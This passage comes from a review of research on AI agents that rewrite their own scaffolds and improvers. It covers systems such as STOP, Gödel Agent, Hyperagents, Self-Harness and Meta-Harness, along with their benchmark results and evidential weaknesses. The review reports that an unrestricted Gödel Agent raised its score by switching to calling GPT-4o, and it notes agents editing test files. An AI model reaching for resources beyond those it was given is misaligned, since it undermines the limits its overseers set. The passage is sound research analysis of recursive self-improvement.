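Liu and colleagues support the idea with a simplified mathematical model in which a scaffold is a list of features, each right or wrong, and a task needs several of them to be right. Suppose an agent fails two tasks that each need five features, and the tasks share two of them. If a single defect caused both failures, it must be in one of the shared features, so the editor has two places to look instead of five. The proof assumes that the failures have a common cause, and in the accompanying simulation the researchers set how much better comparative edits are at fixing defects. When they set no advantage, MGM did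 about as well as HGM. The model gives a reason comparisons could help, but whether they do has to be tested in experiments.

In the experiments, MGM and HGM each had 200 tests and created 24 new agents, using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Liu and colleagues also took the agents from the Polyglot search and tried them on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
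| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the Polyglot search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the Polyglot search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

MGM leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but its agent scored an impressive 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, and 96.9% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen. The comparisons used about as many tokens per edit as the ordinary method.

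It is less clear that the comparisons caused the improvement. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Each kind of comparison made little difference by itself, but together they added 15 points. They may complement each other, or MGM's search may have been lucky. The final agent is certainly good, but another search might not find one like it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, which is the main weakness of their evidence.

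MGM also depends on the archive's history, so it works much like HGM early in a search, when there are few logs to compare. MGM still needs as many tests as HGM.

### Ranking agents before testing them

In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) tried to evaluate new agents more quickly than by benchmark score. In their system, SIFT, a new agent first has to pass a quick check on four tasks. A language model judge then compares the agent's full source code with that of up to ten of the strongest agents so far and picks the better of each pair. The judge doesn't see any benchmark tasks or results.

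SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

An agent with strength 3 should thus beat an agent with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, ranks the agents by them, and chooses a parent with this probability:

$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\, r_b(i) - \beta\, r_a(i) - \eta \log(1+v_i)\big)$$

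Here r_b is the agent's rank according to the judge and r_a is its rank by test score, with 1 the best. The number of times it has been a parent is v. The parameters α, β and η set how much each part matters. If η is 1, the last part divides an agent's weight by 1 + v. Unlike the DGM's similar discount, this one counts every attempt, including those that produce a broken child.

Until an agent has been tested, the search uses its parent's test score, so it can build on the new agent immediately. Ten comparisons by GPT-5.4 cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $6 and takes about 60 times as much processor time. SIFT still runs these tests, starting with the most promising agents, and uses the same 50 tasks for each. Fu and colleagues point out that HGM tests different agents on different random tasks, so an agent may score well because its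 tasks were easy.

With o3-mini solving the tasks and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM had reached 30.7% with the same model after creating 80 agents, while SIFT created at most 30. Fu and colleagues give the cost of the run as $150 in one place and $87 in another. With the small Qwen3-Coder, SIFT scored 31.1% or 32.0%, depending on the judge, which is hardly better than HGM's 30.5%. However, SIFT took 188 to 224 CPU hours, while HGM took 347.

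The judge seems to account for SIFT's lead with o3-mini, since SIFT scored 29.8% without one. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge, it scored 31.6%. SIFT's main weakness as a method of self-improvement is that its best results depend on a judge much stronger than the model inside the agent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the coding model could judge its own changes.

The judge model ranked agents just by reading them. Over 50 agents, its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking by actual Polyglot scores. When the judge saw only the list of changes instead of the complete files, the correlation fell to 0.40.

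In a separate experiment on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks, having a judge read the code was a better way to choose an agent than a short test. The agent with the best score on the 50 search tasks solved 28.1% of the full benchmark, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge chose had solved one task fewer during the search but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The top-scoring agent's main improvement, a step that checked its own work, was switched off by default, which the judge noticed in the code. A benchmark score would not reveal this fault, but the result comes from a single search.

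### Improving without benchmark tests

Ren and colleagues went further and removed benchmark tests from the search altogether. Their system, ELITE, repeats the following procedure for ten generations:

1. A model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. The agent implements each proposal in its own copy of the code, producing seven children of the same parent.
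3. A script discards any child whose code doesn't compile, can't load its tools, or changes files that it isn't allowed to change.
4. The agent reviews summaries of the remaining children, reads the full changes in the most useful ones, and writes a new version of the parent that combines the parts that fit together.
5. Another script checks that this version can call its tools and complete a simple run. If it passes, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

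In one generation, for example, one child had changed the Bash tool to report whether a command had failed, and another had changed it to handle very long output. A tool that combined both changes returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, which used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. They then tested all the final agents on those tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. These are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

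| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Benchmark tests during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE came within 3 points of HGM on SWE-bench Pro and did better on the other two benchmarks, where HGM barely improved on the starting agent and the DGM fell slightly below it. ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, without using any tasks from that benchmark, so the starting agent must have had weaknesses that mattered particularly there. The uneven gains of HGM and the DGM therefore don't show that their searches merely adapted to SWE-bench Pro.

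Judging by the reported rates, ELITE also made more attempts at self-modification per search, about 80 compared with about 59 for HGM and about 25 for the DGM. Some of ELITE's advantage may come from trying more changes with the time and money it saved on tests.

The starting agent was easy to improve, too. When Ren and colleagues later tested the seven children from the first successful generation of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro. A single edit by a capable model, made without any scores to guide it, usually produced most of the gain. This suggests that a designer can improve an agent substantially without repeated benchmark feedback, at least when the scaffold has obvious faults.

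ELITE still needed checks that the program runs. Without them, its final agents scored 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three benchmarks, worse than the starting agent on all of them. Testing children on a benchmark was also still the best way to raise the score on that benchmark. A version that tested the seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks each round and kept the best one produced a final agent that scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. Choosing a child with a judge like SIFT's gave 85.0% and 72.0% on the two SWE-bench sets but only 46.0% on Polyglot. These two alternatives had one run each.

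ELITE's main weakness is that it can't detect a change that works but makes the agent worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted agents scored lower than their parents. ELITE also keeps only one line of descent, so it can't go back to an earlier agent after a bad change. This did little harm over ten generations, but the risk should grow once the obvious faults are gone and the effect of a change is harder to predict from the code.

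Ren and colleagues also tried a stronger starting point, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. ELITE raised its score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. The starting scores look low compared with the 93% to 95% that Liu and Han measured for the same model in three scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent, though on a different set of tasks. The search may therefore have fixed a problem with this set-up, and it would be risky to expect similar gains where the model already works well.

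## Rewriting the procedure that does the improving

The searches described so far improve an agent with a procedure that people wrote. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the coding agent edits its own code, but a fixed prompt determines how o1 diagnoses the agent's failures. ELITE follows the same five steps in every generation. Some researchers have let the system rewrite this procedure too. A better procedure might then find a still better one, and progress could speed up. The agent's score on its tasks isn't enough to tell whether this happens.

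### Better agents and better improvers

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the procedure that proposes changes the "improver". An agent's score can rise round after round while the improver stays the same. In Meta Agent Search, for example, the designer and its instructions never change.

Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the improver with a swap test. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks. The original improver gets ten attempts to change it, and the best resulting agent solves 38. The rewritten improver then gets ten attempts at the same original agent, with the same budget, and its best agent solves 45. The new improver is better by 7 tasks if the difference holds up in repeated runs and on held-out tasks.

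Researchers more often compare a search in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. The DGM's developers did this by having the starting agent make every edit in one search. This comparison measures whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two searches soon work on different agents, so gains from a lucky early edit can be mistaken for the work of a better improver. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improver. Twenty-three reported a related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets.

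### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that improves other programs. It takes a program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model L. It prompts the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u, and returns the best one. This improver is a program too, so it can work on its own code. It only needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

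$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i, L)\big)$$

For each of n tasks, improver I tries to improve the starting program sᵢ, and uᵢ scores the result. An improver is good, by this measure, if it returns good programs. Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

A more recent system, *Skill∞* (2026), does much the same with written instructions for improving an agent's skills. It scores the instructions by the average gain they produce, which ranks them the same way as the average final score if the starting points are the same.

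The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each ten-bit string has a label showing whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement.

GPT-4 wrote various search strategies into the improver. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and develops each of them. It also wrote genetic algorithms, though many couldn't have worked because they changed random characters in the code. Other strategies improved a program one function at a time or used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. A few divided the improver's calls among attempts whose results were uncertain.

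This version of GPT-4 was trained on data up to 2021, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that people published similar scaffolds only later. But the search methods themselves are textbook algorithms, which GPT-4 applied to a new kind of operation, a call to a language model.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five other tasks, without any further changes:

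| Task | Starting program | First improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between strings on a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is close to a swap test, because both improvers start from the same programs. The later one does better on all five tasks, and by a lot on 3-SAT. It may do better partly because it makes more calls. The first improver generates one round of suggestions and stops, while a later improver that Zelikman and colleagues include in their paper can repeat the process until it runs out of calls or stops making progress. On the noisy puzzle, a simple loop that used its whole allowance of calls scored 64.2%, compared with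 about 61% for the first improver.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the improver's average score fell over successive rounds, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 proposed reasonable changes but often implemented them badly. One of its strategies replaced random strings in a program's lines, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. It sometimes produced an improver that returned every program unchanged, which made further progress impossible. Mixtral declined more slowly because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

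A bad edit to an improver does more damage than a bad edit to an ordinary agent, because the broken improver has to make the next edit. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot return to an earlier one.

### Gödel Agent: changing code as it runs

In *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the program that makes the edits is also the program being edited. It reads its own functions in memory and replaces them while running, which Python allows, whereas the DGM edits a copy. The model can inspect the code, test the current version on validation questions, rewrite any part, or start another round. The next round runs on the new code, including any new code for deciding what to change.

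The resulting agents, which used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, scored 64.2 on the mathematics test MGSM, compared with 53.4 for Meta Agent Search. Gödel Agent led by only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the other three tests that Hu and colleagues had used. Even its lead in mathematics is uncertain, because Meta Agent Search's scores varied so much when El and colleagues reran it.

A version without restrictions scored 90.6 in mathematics, mainly because the agent started to call GPT-4o, which scores 89.9 on the test by itself.

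Of 100 runs on MGSM, 4% ended unexpectedly, usually after the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. The score fell at some point in 92% of the runs, but only 14% finished with a lower score than they started with. Without the agent's error handling, the mathematics score dropped from 64.2 to 49.4.

Yin and colleagues also tried the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve its prompts and calls, Gödel Agent replaced the language model with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. This was a sensible solution, but the result was no longer a scaffold because it didn't use a model.

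In other runs on this game, the agent rewrote its improver as well as its method of solving puzzles. It added more detailed error reports, ran trials in parallel and improved its logs. Yin and colleagues didn't test the old and new improvers from the same starting point, so the experiments show that the agent got better at solving puzzles, but not whether its improver got better. The starting method also limited the results. Weak methods gained more than strong ones, but none ended up better than Tree of Thoughts, a published method designed by people.

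### Hyperagents: both parts in one program

The DGM relies on coding ability carrying over to self-modification, which can't work for an agent that reviews papers, because reviewing doesn't involve editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two parts into one editable program. A task agent does the task, and a designer (which the paper calls the meta agent) can rewrite the task agent, its own code, or both.

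The system, called DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and a similar rule for choosing parents. In each round, the parent's designer uses a command line and a file editor to edit a copy of the whole program, which becomes the child. A script then tests the child's task agent and adds the child to the archive if it runs. If that child is later chosen as a parent, its version of the designer makes the next edit.

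Both parts start out very simple. The task agent makes a single call to a model and returns the reply. The designer's only instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase" in a given folder, with no mention of test results or a goal. The DGM's human-written diagnosis prompt is much more detailed.

People still set the tests, the task data, the language models, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents, and the designer can't change them. It can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls, up to a time limit per round.

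The simple start requires a capable model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tried three open models in Hyperagents, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and got only empty or broken edits. It therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its experiments with that system, as Zhang and colleagues did for most of theirs. But Ren and colleagues got useful self-modifications in ELITE from the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the failures may be due as much to the vague instruction as to the models.

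### Results in coding, reviewing and robotics

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians with 95% confidence intervals. On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the score from 14.0% to 34.0% (30.0–38.0) on the 50 main search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0) on the full benchmark. The original DGM reached 30.7% with the same models and number of rounds, so the more general system, which has no diagnosis prompt written for coding, did about as well, or slightly worse.

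A second experiment improved agents for two other tasks together, over 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements. The robot then learns by trial and error to get a high score. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

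The baselines include the original DGM and a customized DGM, for which people rewrote the diagnosis prompt to suit these tasks. Two other baselines are versions of DGM-H, one in which the first designer makes every edit and one without an archive.

| Method | Paper review (share correct) | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
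| Customized DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H, first designer makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The full system clearly beats both of its reduced versions. Its lead over the customized DGM isn't statistically significant for either task, so the designer did roughly as well as a person who rewrites the prompt by hand. It's also uncertain whether the system beats the human-made paper reviewer, whose score of 0.630 lies within the system's interval.

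The robot result is numerically small but interesting because DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, though the search had only involved walking. The customized DGM often got stuck on rewards that taught the robot to stand as tall as it could, which scores 0.348. One early edit that helped DGM-H added a list of the simulator's valid variables, which stopped the agent from using variables that didn't exist.

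The zeros for paper review are misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that accepted almost every paper would be right about half the time, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format, and only the last 20 points or so reflect better judgments. In most runs the first designer evidently failed to fix even the format in 100 rounds, although a person who looked at the test results would probably find the problem at once.

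### Starting the designer in a new field

To measure the designer separately, Zhang and colleagues define "improvement@k". A designer M, which may not change during the test, gets k attempts to modify a task agent A and its descendants:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\ldots,A_k\}} \mathrm{score}(A') - \mathrm{score}(A)$$

In practice, they choose the best new agent on validation tasks and report its gain on separate test tasks.

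The new field was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent reads a solution, along with reference solutions and guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The agent's own score is how often it agrees with a human expert. From each of the five earlier runs on reviewing and robotics, Zhang and colleagues took the program whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving more weight to improvements that took fewer generations. Each designer then got 50 attempts.

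They also moved the two parts of the program separately. These are the gains in each run:

| Part from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts, by run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Designer only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows start with the same simple task agent, so comparing them tests the effect of swapping the designer. The evolved designers gained at least 0.55 in every run, while the initial designer never gained more than 0.13. So DGM-H produced better designers, and what they had learned helped in a field they had never worked in. Designers from the customized DGM gained nothing in the same test, though they apparently lacked a diagnosis prompt customized for grading.

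Two things limit this result. First, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of attempts, but an evolved designer may make more model calls in each attempt. Second, the starting grader also scored 0.0 because its answers were in an unreadable format, so the test mainly separates designers that notice and fix this fault from designers that don't. A harder test would start both designers from a grader that already works.

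Zhang and colleagues ran part of such a test. They gave an evolved designer ProofAutoGrader, a good human-made grader, as its starting point and let the system run for 200 rounds. Agreement with the experts on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They didn't give the first designer the same start, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the designer's evolution.

An outside test suggests that the agents transfer less reliably. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Hyperagents to improve agents on six games. The agents got better at new rounds of the same game in five of the six cases, but at a related game in only two. Hyperagents did best on new rounds of three games, and a method that edits the scaffold but not its own improver did best on the other three. These comparisons measure the finished agents, so they don't contradict the evidence that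 the designer improved.

### What the designers invented

The evolved designers had added several tools to help with their own work, though the instruction mentioned none of them. One read earlier test results and put a summary into the designer's prompt. Another, a performance tracker, saved each generation's scores and compared the average of the last five with that of the five before.

The designers also built a persistent memory, a file of notes for later generations. According to one note, the reviewer from generation 55 was right 63% of the time but rejected too many good papers, while generation 64 was more balanced at 61%. A correction in generation 65 then went too far, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers. The note includes a suggestion to combine the strictness of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64. Learning from past results this way is sensible, but on 100 papers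 the difference between 63% and 61% could easily be chance, so some of the stored lessons may be based on noise.

Other additions warned when a reviewer nearly always gave the same answer, or advised bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end. Zhang and colleagues credit such features, especially tracking and memory, for the gains in grading. They infer this from the code and don't report testing a designer without its memory or tracker. The summary of test results may have been enough to reveal the format problem without either one.

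In a separate experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run it soon came up with a version of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for agents with few children:

$$\text{priority} = \text{score} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here n is the agent's number of children, N is the total number of children, and c sets the size of the bonus. The average test score over reviewing and robotics was 0.491 (0.387–0.512), compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. Like GPT-4 in STOP, the model mostly rediscovered a standard method.

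### Acceleration or a one-time gain?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements can build on each other. The evolved designers worked in a new field, and when DGM-H continued from them, it improved faster at grading than when it started from scratch. They hedge this claim, writing that earlier improvements can "potentially accelerate" later runs.

The final scores are weak evidence for acceleration. After 200 rounds in which the designer could keep rewriting itself, the runs that began with evolved programs reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and the runs from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which isn't a significant difference. Starting with evolved programs saved time but hardly raised the final score. Evolved programs with a fixed designer had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, so another 150 rounds with a designer free to change itself added only 0.010.

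Zhang and colleagues reply that further points are harder to gain near the top, so a small lead may mean more than it seems. That is reasonable, especially as the human-made grader scored only 0.670 on the same test. But it also means the test can't show whether a designer has stopped improving or has just run out of easy gains.

The larger problem is that Hyperagents tested few generations of designers. A run has 100 or 200 rounds, but most produce side branches, and the best grader in one run seems to have needed only five edits to its task code. The transfer test compares only two designers, the first and an evolved one. Showing acceleration would require at least three, with the third improving on the second by more than the second improved on the first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a weaker condition for recursive improvement, that each generation should be better at producing improvements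 than the one before, over several generations. This condition also remains untested for Hyperagents.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) comes closer to measuring how the gains change over time. It gave an original and a rewritten improver the same system and budget, and the rewritten one added 7.2 points while the original added 4.9. Over the next three rounds, the gain per round fell to 1.4 points with rewriting and 0.7 without it, though rewriting delayed the plateau by a round.

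One would expect this if improvements get harder faster than the improver gets better. The balance between these two rates is central to the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In Hyperagents, too, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible, while *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a frozen model limits how good any scaffold it writes can be.

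The Hyperagents results are best read as a large one-time gain. The first designer had no instruction to check the results of its changes, and the evolved designers had learned to check them and keep notes. This made them better at making improvements, but a designer can make this gain only once, and a person could have supplied most of it by writing a better prompt.

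## Building scaffolds from nothing and repairing them from records of failure

The designers in Hyperagents had to learn to look at test results. Several other systems from 2026 give the designer these results from the start, as part of an execution record that also contains every message, command and output from each attempt. Unlike a score, this record often shows why an agent failed.

According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the designer that reads these records is usually a strong model running in a human-written scaffold.

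### Self-Harness: a model repairs its own scaffold

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one frozen model both to attempt the tasks and to propose the edits, instead of relying on a stronger designer. The model does both in the current version of the scaffold. The starting scaffold has little more than a short prompt and tools for files and shell commands. The model can edit only one file, which defines the instructions, tools, sub-agents and limits on a run.

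Each round starts with a search for recurring failures. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system gives every failed attempt a signature with three parts: why the tests rejected the result, what general kind of mistake the agent made, and what role that mistake played in the rejection. For example, two attempts may both run out of time but need different repairs because the agent was repeating a command in one and waiting for a download in the other. The system groups attempts whose signatures match exactly and puts the most common and most repairable groups first.

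The model then proposes edits. Its prompt contains the groups of failures, the editable parts of the scaffold, successful behaviour to preserve, and summaries of earlier edits. It writes several proposals, each with a small change to prevent one kind of failure and a note on what the change might break. It is told to leave out failures that no scaffold could prevent, such as those on tasks too hard for the model.

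Finally, each proposal goes through regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The edited agent attempts the original tasks again, along with a second set whose records the designer never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit when

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_2 \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) > 0$$

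With the model MiniMax M2.5, the starting agent succeeded in 37 of 86 attempts on the first set and 17 of 42 on the second. An edit that raised the first number to 40 and left the second at 17 would pass, but one that raised the first to 50 and lowered the second to 16 would fail, despite its much larger total gain.

The tests matter because designers are bad at predicting what their edits will break. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a designer's predictions with what happened after each edit. BestHub's summary of that work, *Can Harnesses Self‑Evolve?*, reports that 33.7% of the tasks the designer expected to fix were fixed, about five times the rate for random guesses. But only 11.8% of the tasks it expected to break did break, and it did not predict about eight in nine of the breakages.

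Self-Harness merges all the edits that pass in a round after testing them only separately. Merged edits can interfere with each other. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the effects of four groups of changes, tested one at a time, added up to a gain of 8.8 points, but the four together gained 7.3. One of the four, a rewritten system prompt, lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own.

### One failure, from record to repair

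One of the tasks was to write a script, extract.js, that reads a compiled program and outputs data from it as JSON. With the starting scaffold, the smallest of the three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the script but then got errors when it tried to overwrite and edit the file. It kept trying, eventually deleted the file, and stopped. The tests failed because the script no longer existed.

The record shows that the model wrote the script, then lost it while trying to recover from a tool error. A person who saw only the test result might conclude that the model couldn't write the script. A scaffold can address the problem of lost files, especially if it recurs across tasks.

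Qwen proposed a short piece of code that checks for tool errors between the model's turns. When it finds one, it adds a message to the prompt with instructions to stop exploring, find the missing file and create it at once. With the edited scaffold, the agent recreated extract.js, corrected how it read the program and wrote the output. It checked the JSON before stopping, and extract.js was still there when the tests ran.

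The repair worked here, but it is crude. Judging by the name of the condition in the code, the message appears after any tool error, although its text attributes the error to a missing file or directory. This could mislead the agent when a command fails for another reason. The regression tests would catch the problem only if it caused enough failures on the tasks in the two sets.

The other edits kept in Qwen's final scaffold for this benchmark are all sentences in the instructions. They require the agent to check for missing Python modules, make a change after at most three steps of exploration, and never repeat a failed command exactly. MiniMax's edits include an instruction to create a first version of the required output early and a message after 50 tool calls that tells the agent to stop repeating itself. An experienced engineer could have written any of these edits after reading the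 same records.

### How much Self-Harness improved

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains varied command-line tasks, of which they kept 64. They also used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps such as Venmo and Spotify. These are the success rates on the second set of tasks, before and after the search:

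| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (33 tasks) | AppWorld (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The paper calls these tasks "held-out" because the designer never sees their records, but they help decide which edits are kept, so they don't independently test the final scaffold. The acceptance rule also nearly guarantees that the measured scores will rise, since it rejects any edit that lowers either one. An edit with no effect would pass about 30% of the time, because each count has slightly better than even odds of staying the same or rising by chance.

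This matters most for Terminal-Bench, where each percentage in the table comes from two attempts at each of 21 tasks. MiniMax rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, or from 17 successes to 26. On the tasks whose failures the designer had studied, it gained only 7 points, from 43.0% to 50.0%. The edits should have helped at least as much on those tasks, so part of the 21-point gain is probably luck that the acceptance rule preserved.

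The AppWorld gains are too large to explain this way. GLM-5's successes rose from 74 to 140 in 180 attempts. In one Venmo task, the original agent had read only the first page of transactions and given a written answer when the task called only for an action. The edited agent read every page, changed all 12 records and gave no answer. Reading every page would help with many apps, but leaving the answer empty may just be how AppWorld expects an agent to finish.

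Whether a scaffold can repair a failure depends on the cause. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) calls a failure recoverable if the agent would plausibly have succeeded by acting differently at a step it could already carry out, and if the correction can be stated in advance as a rule. The extract.js failure meets both conditions. In C and C++, recoverable failures often occur when the agent builds the program, while in other languages the agent more often edits test files by mistake. The paper had a model develop scaffolds from a minimal one. These did at least as well as the human-made mini-SWE-agent in 14 of 24 combinations of model and language, but in Python they barely improved on the minimal scaffold with any of the three models.

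*HarnessX* (2026), which also repairs scaffolds from execution records, found a similar pattern, with an average gain of 14.5 points. Individual gains ranged from 0 to 44 points, and the weakest agent gained the most. These repairs may still suit only the tasks used in the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found an average gain of zero on separate tasks.

### Meta-Harness: every record in a folder

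Self-Harness condenses the records before the designer sees them, whereas *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves them intact. It keeps a folder for every scaffold it has tried, with the source code, scores and full execution records. The designer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It searches these folders with ordinary commands, as a programmer would search a project.

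Testing one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too many to fit in a prompt, so the designer has to choose what to read. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round and referred to more than 20 earlier scaffolds. It then wrote new candidates, a script tested them, and the results went into new folders. The script has no rule for choosing a parent, so the designer can start from any earlier scaffold or combine ideas from several. A typical search takes a few hours and tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

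In one search on Terminal-Bench, the designer used this history to identify a likely cause of its early failures. Its first two candidates each combined a structural change to the program with a change to the prompt, and both scored worse than the original. The designer noticed that both included the prompt change and suspected that this had caused the declines. With only the two scores, it could easily have blamed the structural changes. It then tested the structural changes without the new prompt, and later tried a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold. That addition became the best candidate in the search.

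The best evidence that the records help comes from an experiment on text classification. The frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, sees labelled examples one at a time and then has to label new texts, such as descriptions of criminal cases. The scaffold determines which examples to store and show again. Lee and colleagues varied what the designer could see and measured accuracy on the texts that guided the search:

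| What the designer sees | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With the full records, the median candidate beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. Summaries written by a language model did not help. In a related comparison, the designer wrote each scaffold without building on earlier attempts, and the best one scored 44.2%. So a history of code and scores did no better than no history. This may explain why El and colleagues found that Meta Agent Search worked as well without its earlier discoveries, since its archive also contained only code and scores.

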